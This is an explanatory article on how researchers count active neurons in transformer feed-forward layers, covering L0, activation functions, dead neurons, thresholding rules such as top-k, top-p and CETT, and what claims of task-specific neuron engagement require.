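# L0 and activation sparsity as measures of which neurons a model engages for a task

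## Neurons, activations and what counts as engaged

Activation sparsity is the share of a neural network's neurons that are inactive or nearly inactive while the network processes an input. Different inputs activate different neurons, so researchers who study language models count the active ones and treat the result as a sign of which parts of the model a task engages. The simplest count is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a list of activations. Two tasks may differ in L0 or in which neurons they activate. Whether this means the model uses different mechanisms for them depends on what the researcher counted as a neuron, where in the model they measured activations, and how they reduced a long text to a single number.

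### The feed-forward layer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers usually count active neurons in the feed-forward part. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that this part accounts for most of the computation until texts become extremely long, which is why engineers who want to skip inactive neurons look there first.

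The original, plain version of the layer takes a token's vector x, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a longer vector, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length:

h = ReLU(W_in x), output = W_out h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Some versions also add constant terms.) In the base model from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), x has 768 entries and h has 3,072. That ratio of four is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

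Most current models use a gated version instead, which computes two long vectors from x and multiplies them together entry by entry:

h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down h

Here σ is an activation function, a fixed curve that the layer applies to each entry separately, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gated layer has three matrices and the plain one has two, so Shazeer shortened h from 3,072 entries to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. A count of 500 active entries would be 16% of the plain layer and 24% of the gated one. The activation ratio, the fraction of neurons counted as active, is therefore safer than the raw count for comparing models.

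A neuron is one coordinate of h, together with the weights that read into it from x and the weights that write out of it. Its activation is the number that the coordinate takes on one token. Writing d_i for the i-th column of W_down, the layer's output is a plain sum:

output = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … + h_n d_n

Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks the gated layer up in this way. This decomposition makes it sensible to count neurons, because a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing and the model could skip it without changing the result. But a small activation does not guarantee a small contribution. Suppose two neurons have vectors d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 3), with activations of 2 and 0.5. They contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). The second activation is a quarter of the first, but the second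 contribution is three quarters as long as the first.

People also find the count meaningful because the active neurons can be read as the memories that the model retrieved. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the layer as a memory store. The weights that read into a neuron are a key that matches some pattern in the text, the vector that the neuron writes is the stored value, and the activation is the coefficient on that value. The paper conjectures that each value represents the distribution of tokens that tends to follow the pattern, but the sum above does not depend on this conjecture.

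### Why only ReLU gives exact zeros

GELU and SiLU, the usual alternatives to ReLU, are smooth curves. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input; SiLU (also called Swish) multiplies it by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For positive inputs all three functions give similar answers. They part ways below zero:

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
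| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. GELU and SiLU shrink negative inputs but, rounding aside, output exactly zero only when the input is zero, which almost never happens. So in a model with GELU or SiLU, the number of non-zero activations is close to the total number of neurons on every input, and we can't learn anything about the task from that count.

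Models whose neurons rarely output exact zeros are the norm. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, the gated layer with SiLU. Shazeer's results suggest that the loss of exact zeros was something of an accident. On held-out text, his plain ReLU model scored a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower means better prediction), the gated layer with ReLU scored 1.645, and SwiGLU scored 1.636. Most of the gain came from adding the gate. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the gated layer gained another 0.009, which is no larger than the run-to-run spread he recorded for SwiGLU in shorter training runs. He had no theory of why the gated layers work.

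### How many, and which ones

L0 is the number of nonzero entries of h. For h = (0, 3, 0, −0.2, 0), L0 is 2, the activation ratio is 40%, and the activation sparsity is 60%.

People often call L0 a norm, a mathematical measure of a vector's length, but it doesn't meet the requirement that doubling a vector doubles its norm. Doubling h gives (0, 6, 0, −0.4, 0), and L0 is still 2. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* therefore describes it as a pseudo-norm. L0 also counts an activation of 0.0001 the same as an activation of 100.

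When no entry is exactly zero, researchers use a thresholded L0, which counts the entries whose size exceeds a cut-off. This count depends on the vector's scale. With a cut-off of 0.3, the example vector has one active neuron, but doubling the vector gives it two. Neuroscientists also use cut-offs for living cells; in the recordings that *Sparse Coding Models* analyses, a unit counted as active if it fired more than four spikes.

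All of these figures measure how many neurons are active. A claim about which parts of a model a task engages needs the active set, meaning the identities of the active neurons, and the count gives very little information about that. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, a French sentence might activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 while a line of Python activates 6, 7 and 8. Both inputs have an L0 of 3, but they share no active neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 3.5 × 10²⁶ possible active sets with an L0 of 10. Two tasks can therefore have equal counts with no overlap, or unequal counts with heavy overlap, since the smaller active set may sit entirely inside the larger.

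### From one token to a whole text

A neuron has a separate activation on every token, so a prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 activation vectors per layer. Researchers have to choose how to combine them, and that choice can determine which neurons count as engaged.

If a prompt has three tokens and each has 10 active neurons, the average L0 is 10. The union, the set of neurons active on at least one token, contains 10 neurons if the three active sets are identical and 30 if they don't overlap. The intersection, the set active on all three tokens, contains between 0 and 10. "The number of neurons the prompt activates" could mean any of these three counts. In a plain ReLU layer, averaging the three activation vectors and then counting the non-zero entries gives the size of the union, because activations are never negative and so can't cancel.

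The union of active neurons across tokens also grows with the length of the text. If each neuron had a 5% chance of being active on each token, independently of the others, then 99.4% of neurons would be active at least once in 100 tokens. Real neurons are not independent from token to token, and the true figure is probably lower, but adding a token can never shrink the union. An experimenter who uses the union to compare short factual questions with long mathematics problems will tend to find that mathematics engages more neurons, but the difference may reflect only length. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, as does reading only the last token, though the latter discards whatever the model did earlier in the text.

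### Population and lifetime sparsity

The vocabulary of sparseness came to this subject largely from neuroscience, where the word has two meanings. Population sparsity is how few neurons respond to one input. Lifetime sparsity is how few inputs one neuron responds to. In a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, population sparsity describes a column and lifetime sparsity describes a row. Here 1 marks an active neuron:

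| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% of inputs |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Neurons active | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

Population sparsity is high because three quarters of the neurons are silent on every input. But the only neuron that ever responds has no lifetime sparsity, and its activity carries no information about which input the network received. If the four 1s move onto the diagonal, so that input 1 activates A, input 2 activates B, and so on, L0 is still 1 on every input. Each neuron now responds to a single input, however, so L0 alone cannot distinguish the two networks. The opposite mismatch occurs when input 4 activates all four neurons and the other inputs activate none. Each neuron is then highly selective, but population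 sparsity on input 4 is zero.

With yes-or-no counts, the average over all rows equals the average over all columns, because both are the filled share of the table. The mismatch appears in individual rows and columns, and an average that includes the permanently silent neurons will hide it. A pattern similar to the table above occurs in the rat auditory cortex. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of neurons there responded vigorously to any given tone, although the neurons were broadly tuned. The fraction was small partly because half of the cells did not respond significantly to any of the sounds.

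Brain cells fire at graded rates, so neuroscientists wanted a measure that did not need a yes-or-no verdict on each cell. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, used the square of the average firing rate divided by the average of the squared rates:

a = (mean of r)² / mean of r²

They were modelling networks that store memories, and found that the number of patterns such a network can hold depends mainly on a. When every cell is either off or firing at one fixed rate, a equals the fraction of cells that are on. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, apply the formula both across neurons for one stimulus and across stimuli for one neuron. For 29 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, tested with 20 images, both averages came to 0.77. They attribute the match to the neurons' independence,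 since the response profiles of different cells had an average correlation of only 0.049. Whether the same holds for a language model would need to be checked.

A low a means a sparse code, but a common variant reverses the scale, which can mislead readers. The variant is (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of neurons or stimuli, and a value near 1 means sparse. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* credits it to Vinje and Gallant. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses it to measure both population and lifetime sparsity in the units of an artificial network.

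### Where the numbers come from

Two studies that report "activation sparsity" can be measuring different vectors. Szatkowski and colleagues distinguish four vectors in a gated layer: the input x, the up-projection W_up x, the gate σ(W_gate x), and the intermediate vector h. The last three have one entry per neuron. The input's entries do not correspond to the layer's neurons, and they have not just passed through an activation function that pushes them towards zero, so Luo and colleagues set "input sparsity" aside. Other researchers measure the last hidden state, which is the vector the final layer produces for the last input token and the model uses to predict the next token. Its coordinates are not feed-forward neurons either, so a sparse last hidden state is not evidence that few neurons were active.

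A neuron can look active by its gate value but inactive by its entry in the intermediate vector h, or the reverse. This is rare with ReLU, since a gate value of zero makes the entry in h zero too. With SiLU, suppose one neuron has a gate value of −0.27 and an up-projection of 10, while another has a gate value of 2.86 and an up-projection of 0.05. The second neuron looks more active by its gate value, but the first has the larger entry in h by magnitude (−2.7 versus 0.14). Since W_down multiplies h, h is arguably the better measure of what the neuron did, although the gate takes less computation. When Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed small entries in each vector of Google's Gemma 3 models, they could zero the most entries in the intermediate vector before accuracy suffered.

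### What engagement would require

A claim that a model engages a neuron for a task must first show that the neuron is active. It must specify which vector was measured, what counts as active and how tokens were combined. Activity is also the weakest evidence of engagement, because a neuron that responds to commas will be active throughout a set of arithmetic problems if the problems contain commas, even if it plays no part in the arithmetic.

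The claim therefore also requires the neuron to be selective, meaning more active on the task than on other inputs of similar length, format and vocabulary. Selectivity concerns the rows of the table, and a count taken on the task alone cannot measure it.

A neuron can meet both conditions and still make no difference to what the model does, because later layers may not use its output. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) compares how concentrated activations and gradients are in a recurrent network, an older type of language model, with 200 units per layer. A unit's gradient is the rate at which the prediction error changes as the unit's activation changes. When the word to be predicted was common, the gradients in the top layer were concentrated on a few units but the activations were not, so activation was a poor indicator of which units the prediction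 relied on.

The direct test is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how the output changes. Saphra and Lopez cite an early version by Li and colleagues, who erased one dimension of a network at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing, but setting it to its average can change the output considerably. If a neuron usually sits at 2 and falls to 0 on arithmetic, using the average puts 2 d_i back into the output, and the model may do worse. In that case the neuron's silence was part of how the model handled the task, and a list of active neurons would omit it. A causal claim about active neurons requires showing that ablating them harms performance on the task more than ablating an equal number of other neurons does, and that it harms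 performance on other tasks less.

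## Counting active neurons in ReLU models

In a model with ReLU layers, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so researchers can count the active ones without choosing a threshold. They run text through the model, record the vector h in each feed-forward layer for each token, and count its non-zero entries. Then they average over all tokens and report each layer's average L0 or activation ratio. In a gated layer, the up-projection can make an entry of h negative, so the count must include negative entries too.

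The average still depends on which tokens are counted. Software often pads short texts to a common length, and including the padding tokens would distort the average. Many models also place a marker at the start of every text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, excluded this marker from part of their analysis of Meta's OPT models because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

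### The lazy neuron study

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of this kind. It showed how widespread sparse activations are in transformers, though others had noticed the sparsity earlier. The researchers measured T5, which learned by filling in missing stretches of web text, and ViT, which classifies images. The base versions of both models have 3,072 neurons per layer. ViT normally uses GELU, so they replaced it with ReLU to get exact zeros, and accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

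Before training, about half of T5's activations were non-zero, because random weights produce roughly as many positive numbers as negative ones. After training, the average across layers was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The paper's abstract gives the average as 3.0%. ViT averaged 6.3%. T5's figures were almost the same on text outside its training set and changed little when Li and colleagues trained it further to answer questions.

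Different tokens activate different neurons in T5, so its low average does not come from the same few neurons being active on every token while the rest never are. Li and colleagues checked this on 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, a few were active on around half, and every neuron was active at least once. The other layers looked similar. T5 therefore has lifetime sparsity as well as population sparsity.

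Larger models activated a smaller percentage of their neurons. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, this percentage fell below 1% in many middle layers of the 32-layer model but stayed above 1% in every layer of the shallower models. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number, so whether a wider model appears to engage more or fewer neurons depends on which measure is used.

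### Sparsity from random data

One possible explanation for these low counts is the structure of the data. Language and images contain patterns, and the model may assign neurons to those patterns, so an input that contains only a few patterns would activate only a few neurons. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training ViT on data with progressively less structure.

They first replaced image labels with random ones. The activation ratio fell when up to 70% of labels were replaced. When all of them were replaced, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They then replaced the images with random pixels, and again every layer stayed below 10%. Both training sets were finite, so the model could still memorise them, and perhaps memorising produces sparsity. In a third experiment, they kept generating new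 random images with random labels, so the model never saw the same pair twice. The middle layers became considerably denser, with around 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% in an untrained network.

Li and colleagues trained networks with a single ReLU layer on an endless supply of random images, each with a random label from ten classes. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing, and the activation ratio fell close to zero. Because the labels are random, a network can do no better than give every class the same probability, and one way to do that is to switch off its neurons.

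Li and colleagues suspect that the sparsity comes from the early steps of training, and they prove a result about a simplified case. Take a network whose last two layers are a ReLU and a matrix of random output weights. Let y be the target output, d_i the vector that neuron i writes, and p_i the number that enters its ReLU. If the loss is half the squared distance between output and target, then for an active neuron

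gradient with respect to p_i = h_i‖d_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} h_j (d_j · d_i) − y · d_i

At initialisation the output vectors are random, average to zero, and are unrelated to one another and to the target, so on average the second and third terms vanish and the first is positive. Training moves against the gradient, so it reduces the activation. An untrained neuron's output points in an arbitrary direction, so its contribution is on average noise, and reducing it lowers the error. The argument holds for any target, including random labels. A similar result can be proved for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use.

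The proof covers only the start of training, because after the first updates the output weights are no longer independent of the targets. The expected push also fades as h_i approaches zero, so the theorem explains why activations shrink but does not by itself explain why so many neurons end up at exactly zero. The measurements fit this account. T5's activation ratio drops early and then levels off, and in BERT the ReLU's inputs start centred on zero and soon shift towards negative values.

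Given these controls, a low L0 is not by itself evidence of specialised computation. Training on noise also yields a few per cent of active neurons, so finding that 3% are active during arithmetic does not show that the model has a compact arithmetic module. But the controls varied the training data and did not test whether one trained model uses more neurons on some inputs than on others, so a difference in L0 between two tasks could still be informative.

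### Differences between layers

A single average for a whole model hides large differences between its layers. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They measured the share of neurons active on one token, on at least one token of a 512-token sequence, and on at least one token of a batch of 8,192:

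| Layer | One token | Sequence | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first layer has more active neurons per token than the last, but the last layer uses seven times as many neurons across the batch. The table therefore shows that the average L0 and the union over tokens can rank layers in opposite orders. The difference arises because the first layer reuses the same small pool of neurons. Among neurons that were active at all in a sequence, the median one was active on 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and 0.6% in the last. Wild and Anderson hypothesize that the first layer encodes information in graded values of shared neurons, while the last layer uses its neurons more like on-off switches.

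The number of neurons in use is also a poor guide to how many the data require. Wild and Anderson trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. Most layers left about the same fraction unused as before, though they should have used nearly all their neurons if the first model had needed exactly the ones it used. The smaller model also performed substantially worse. The number of neurons in use also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. With the same data and objective, the first layer used 37.4% of its neurons per batch at a third of the usual peak rate, compared with 13.3% at the usual rate.

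Which layers have the most active neurons varies between models. In T5, the first few and last few layers tend to be denser than the middle ones, whereas in Wild and Anderson's model the second, third and fourth layers have the highest per-token counts. The trend with the total number of layers is also uncertain, since Wild and Anderson found no clear change in per-token use between models of 6, 10 and 14 layers.

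### Fewer than 30 neurons out of 5,632

Engineers can push the count much lower by penalising activity during training. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, did this so that graphics processors could skip the inactive neurons. They trained gated models with ReLU and added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the average absolute size of the activations:

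training loss = prediction error + λ × average of |h_i| over neurons, tokens and layers

Their main analysis uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, trained with a penalty weight of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. On 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens, it averaged fewer than 30 active neurons per layer, or about 0.5%. The same model trained without the penalty averaged 911, or 16%. Mean accuracy on seven reasoning and common-sense benchmarks was 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it, and the penalty raised prediction error by less than 2%. Two models can therefore do the same tasks about equally well while their L0 differs by a factor of 30, which makes comparing counts across models a poor way to learn what the tasks require.

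Within the penalised model, the number of active neurons varied by layer, token and position. The first two layers were the least active, and the average then rose to a peak around layer 6 of 28. Cetin and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work that places much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval at such depths. Their other models weaken this reading, because the peak moved when the penalty changed. Without the penalty it was around layer 13, and with a penalty five times as strong there were two peaks, one around the second layer and one at the last. The location of the peak is therefore not a reliable sign of where reasoning happens, unless reasoning also moves with the penalty.

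The tokens with the lowest counts were often fragments of web addresses, such as "doi", "gov" and "nih", or the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Those with the highest counts included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring". Counts were also much higher for the first few tokens of a text and fell steeply with position. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model uses more computation on tokens that carry a lot of information and at positions where earlier context is missing.

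That is plausible, but their evidence for it is a short list of tokens from each extreme and a curve over positions. Position could matter for other reasons. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that respond to a token's position whatever the text contains, including some that are active only at the first few positions. Such neurons may not exist in Cetin and colleagues' model, which, unlike OPT, does not receive each token's position as an explicit input.

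Whatever their cause, both patterns can produce differences between tasks that have nothing to do with reasoning. Early tokens make up a larger share of a short prompt, which raises its average L0. Chemistry questions may have a higher L0 than questions about everyday objects just because they contain words like "formaldehyde". Comparing tokens at the same positions would remove the effect of position but not the effect of vocabulary.

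### Dead neurons

A dead neuron is inactive on every input. With ReLU this can become permanent, because a neuron that outputs zero on all inputs also has a gradient of zero, so training stops adjusting its input weights. It can still become active if earlier layers change its inputs. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 12.2% of neurons were inactive on the first training batch and active by the end of training.

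Voita and colleagues looked for dead neurons in OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, mathematics problems, code and legal texts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some of these neurons may respond only to rare words. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to just a few tokens, usually variants of the same word, and such a neuron would look dead if those tokens were missing from the sample. Whether a neuron counts as dead therefore depends on the sample, and a study that uses 8,192 tokens applies a very different standard from one that uses 20 million.

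Dead neurons lower the activation ratio whatever the task. Suppose that 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead, and that one task activates 60 neurons per token and another activates 90. The activation ratios are 6% and 9%, but among the living neurons they are 20% and 30%. The second task activates 1.5 times as many neurons either way, so tasks can still be compared within this layer. The ratio is misleading for comparing layers or models, because a layer with many dead neurons will look selective even if its living neurons activate on almost every input.

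Cetin and colleagues showed that the number of neurons a model uses can change substantially while its average L0 stays the same. In their penalised model, over 30% of neurons became permanently inactive, or dead. They then retrained it, repeatedly resetting the gate weights of any dead neurons part of the way towards random values. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the average L0 stayed at 29. Benchmark accuracy was 46.6%.

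Wild and Anderson tested whether inactive neurons matter by ablating them. After 5% of training, they took every neuron that was inactive throughout a batch, about 30% of the total, and held it at zero for the rest of the run. Accuracy did not differ detectably from that of the normal model. When they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, performance collapsed. They also found that few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did so afterwards. They therefore question the usual view that neurons die by accident, when an unusually large update permanently inactivates them.

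The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, can also kill neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, a popular optimiser for large models. Muon can give some neurons persistently smaller updates than others, until they contribute almost nothing. They found such neurons in publicly available models trained with Muon, concentrated in the early layers. In their own training runs, they prevented the problem by using a modified optimiser.

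### The move away from ReLU

This way of counting fails on most current language models, which no longer use ReLU. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU and no penalty, benchmark accuracy rose slightly, to 47.1%, and the average L0 was 5,632, every neuron in the layer. Neurons may well still tend towards inactivity without ReLU. Li and colleagues found that in a BERT model with GELU, the inputs to the activation function shift towards negative values during training, much as they do with ReLU, so many of its neurons probably have outputs close to zero on any given token.

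## Thresholds for models without exact zeros

SiLU and GELU almost never output exactly zero, and neither does the up-projection in a gated layer. Nearly every entry of h is therefore non-zero, so L0 is about equal to the layer's width for any task.

Most of these non-zero entries still have very little effect. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a mixture of web and encyclopaedia text through Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which uses SiLU, and measured the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output. In every layer, most contributions were small and a few were large. But a long tail of small values has no obvious gap between active and inactive neurons, so researchers have to choose a threshold.

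Their rules can give very different counts for the same activations. Take a layer of ten neurons with the activations

A = (4, 4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

### A fixed cut-off

The simplest rule is the thresholded L0, which uses a fixed cut-off τ:

neuron i is active if |h_i| > τ

All ten neurons in A are active with τ = 0.1, but only two are with τ = 1. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the inputs of a model's linear layers, with τ chosen by rule of thumb or from data. One of those inputs is h, which W_down multiplies. The others, such as the inputs to the attention part, are not feed-forward neurons, so a sparsity figure for the whole model also counts values from those other inputs.

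The absolute value matters in SiLU models. Some earlier thresholded counts treated a neuron as inactive whenever its gate value fell below a small positive number. This is harmless with ReLU, whose gate values are never negative, but Luo and colleagues point out that with SiLU it discards negative outputs that are too large to ignore. Taking the absolute value of the gate only partly fixes this. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a cut-off of 0.3 on the gate still classifies every neuron with a negative gate input as inactive, even if a large up-projection makes its entry in h substantial. Applying the cut-off to the absolute value of h avoids this.

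The main weakness of a fixed cut-off is that the count depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to find one τ that suits a whole model. Zhang and colleagues found that the average size of a neuron's output in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth. A single cut-off on output size would therefore count more neurons as active in later layers than in early ones, even if the layers' output sizes were distributed identically apart from scale. Setting a separate cut-off for each layer removes this difference but requires a way to choose each one.

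### Fixing the number of active neurons

Top-k avoids the problem of scale by ranking neurons within each vector:

neuron i is active if |h_i| is among the k largest

With k = 2, top-k counts the two large neurons in A as active. With k = 3, it also counts one of the eight identical neurons, chosen arbitrarily. A quantile works the same way, because counting the top 20% of a ten-neuron vector as active is top-k with k = 2.

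With top-k, the researcher chooses the number of active neurons in advance. If k = 500, every layer has 500 active neurons per token, whether the task is arithmetic or poetry. Top-k therefore can't show that one task engages more neurons than another, but it can show that they engage different neurons. The fixed count may even make that comparison easier, because the active sets are the same size.

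A quantile is less restrictive if it is computed over a reference corpus rather than separately for each vector. Luo and colleagues treat one such method, CATS, as equivalent to top-k, because it gives each layer its own cut-off but targets the same expected sparsity in all of them. If the cut-offs then stay fixed, only the average sparsity on the reference corpus is predetermined. A task with larger activations than the reference text will have more active neurons, so sparsity can differ between tasks even though every layer has the same average on the reference corpus.

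Forcing every layer to keep the same number of neurons may also reduce accuracy. *First Activations Matter* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods that select neurons while LLaMA-2 7B reads a prompt and then use only those neurons to generate the answer. Griffin uses top-k, while the paper's own method sets a cut-off for each layer and lets the number of neurons vary. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the full model scored 45.8%, the paper's method 44.8% and Griffin 43.6%. The gap between the two methods is evidence against top-k only to the extent that they kept similar numbers of neurons overall.

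### Top-p

With top-p, the researcher fixes a share of the total activity instead of a number of neurons. The L1 total of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. The active set is the smallest set S of neurons that holds at least a fraction p of this total:

Σ_{i in S} |h_i| ≥ p × Σ_i |h_i|

To find it, we sort the neurons by absolute activation and add these values, largest first, until the sum reaches the target. The L1 total of A is 4 + 4 + 8 × 0.2 = 9.6. For p = 0.9 the target is 8.64. The two large neurons supply 8, and three small ones bring the sum to 8.6, just short of the target. Adding a fourth passes the target, so six neurons count as active. For p = 0.8 the target is 7.68, and the two large neurons are enough.

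| Rule | Setting | Active neurons in A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | τ = 0.1 | 10 |
| Fixed cut-off | τ = 1 | 2 |
| Top-k | k = 3 | 3 |
| Top-p | p = 0.9 | 6 |
| Top-p | p = 0.8 | 2 |

The top-p count does not change when all activations double, and it can differ between tokens, layers and tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues chose top-p partly because the same p gave similar sparsity in the middle layers of different models, whereas a suitable k has to be found for each model.

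But top-p makes a neuron's status depend on the other neurons in its layer. If one of the 4s in A becomes 400, that neuron alone holds 98.6% of the total. At p = 0.9 it is then the only active neuron, and the other 4 becomes inactive without changing. Some language models contain a few extremely large values, known as massive activations. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that these caused the unusually high sparsity they measured in a few layers, particularly in the gates of the largest Gemma 3 model. Top-p can also count too many neurons as active when activity is weak but even. Ten neurons at 0.001 each give nine active neurons at p = 0.9, more than A has. A difference in top-p counts between two tasks therefore reflects how evenly activity is spread, and may not reflect how much activity there is.

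The count also depends on the choice of the L1 total. Szatkowski and colleagues tested versions of top-p that raise each absolute activation to a power before adding them up. For A at p = 0.9, square roots give nine active neurons, plain absolute values give six, and squares give two. They also tested max-p, which counts a neuron as active if its absolute activation is at least a fraction p of the largest in the vector.

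With the inactive neurons zeroed, top-k and all three versions of top-p gave nearly the same curve of accuracy against sparsity. Max-p did worse in some settings. The choice among these first four rules therefore matters little to an engineer, who can adjust p or k to reach the desired sparsity. It matters more to a researcher who reports the number of active neurons at one setting, because p = 0.9 can select two, six or nine neurons depending on the version of top-p.

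### The size of a neuron's output

All of these rules rank neurons by the size of a number inside the layer. But the rest of the model receives only the layer's output, to which neuron i adds the vector n_i = h_i d_i, where d_i is its column of W_down. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the cut-off to the length of this vector:

neuron i is active if ‖n_i‖ ≥ ε, where ‖n_i‖ = |h_i| × ‖d_i‖

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose one of the large neurons in A has a column of length 0.1 and one of the small neurons has a column of length 5. Their outputs have lengths 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the neuron with the smaller activation contributes more. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if all columns have the same length. Zhang and colleagues use "activation value" to mean the gate value alone, which also leaves out the up-projection.

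Another reason to prefer the output is that the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. For any neuron in a gated layer, doubling its column of W_down and halving its row of W_up leaves the model's function unchanged. But this halves the neuron's activation, so a cut-off on |h_i| might reclassify it as inactive. Its output vector, and hence ‖n_i‖, stays the same.

The length of an output vector still leaves out its direction. Two neurons with equally long outputs in opposite directions cancel, yet both count as active. A neuron can also produce a long vector that has no effect on later layers, which is why some researchers instead rank neurons by their estimated effect on the model's final output. The threshold ε, like τ, also needs a different value in each layer.

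### CETT

Zhang and colleagues choose ε for each layer by limiting the error that results from dropping the inactive neurons. Their measure is the cumulative error of tail truncation, or CETT. Let D be the set of neurons whose output is shorter than ε. Then

CETT = ‖Σ_{i in D} n_i‖ / ‖Σ_i n_i‖

The numerator is the length of the dropped neurons' combined output and the denominator is the length of the layer's full output, so a CETT of 0.2 means that dropping these neurons moves the output by a fifth of its length. The researcher sets an upper bound on CETT, and the search for ε in a layer then runs as follows:

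1. Run sample text through the model and record the length of every neuron's output on every token.
2. Take quantiles of these lengths, usually 1,000 of them, as candidate cut-offs.
3. Try the middle candidate. Add up the output vectors of the neurons below it and compute the CETT.
4. If the CETT is within the bound, record this cut-off as the best so far and continue with the higher candidates. If not, continue with the lower ones.
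5. Halve the range in this way until no candidates are left, and use the best cut-off recorded.

All layers share the same bound but have different cut-offs. The cut-offs stay fixed after the search, so the number of active neurons can still vary between tokens and between tasks.

In LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues could drop about 70% of neurons before the average CETT reached 0.2. Average performance on six benchmarks fell by about 1% at that point, and by more than 5% when they dropped 95% of neurons. They could drop so many partly because CETT adds the dropped neurons' output vectors rather than the lengths of those vectors. For example, if 100 dropped neurons have outputs of length 0.1 at right angles to one another, the sum of the outputs has length 1, while the sum of their lengths is 10.

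With the activations in A, the number of active neurons depends on the directions of the columns of W_down. Suppose every column has length 1. If all ten columns are at right angles, the eight small neurons have a combined output of length √(8 × 0.04) = 0.57, the full output has length 5.69, and dropping the small neurons gives a CETT of 0.10. With a bound of 0.2, the layer has two active neurons. Now suppose the activations are the same but the eight small neurons all write in the same direction, at right angles to the large ones. Their combined output has length 1.6, and dropping them gives a CETT of 0.27, which is over the bound. No cut-off can separate the small neurons from each other, because their outputs are equally long, so all ten neurons are active.

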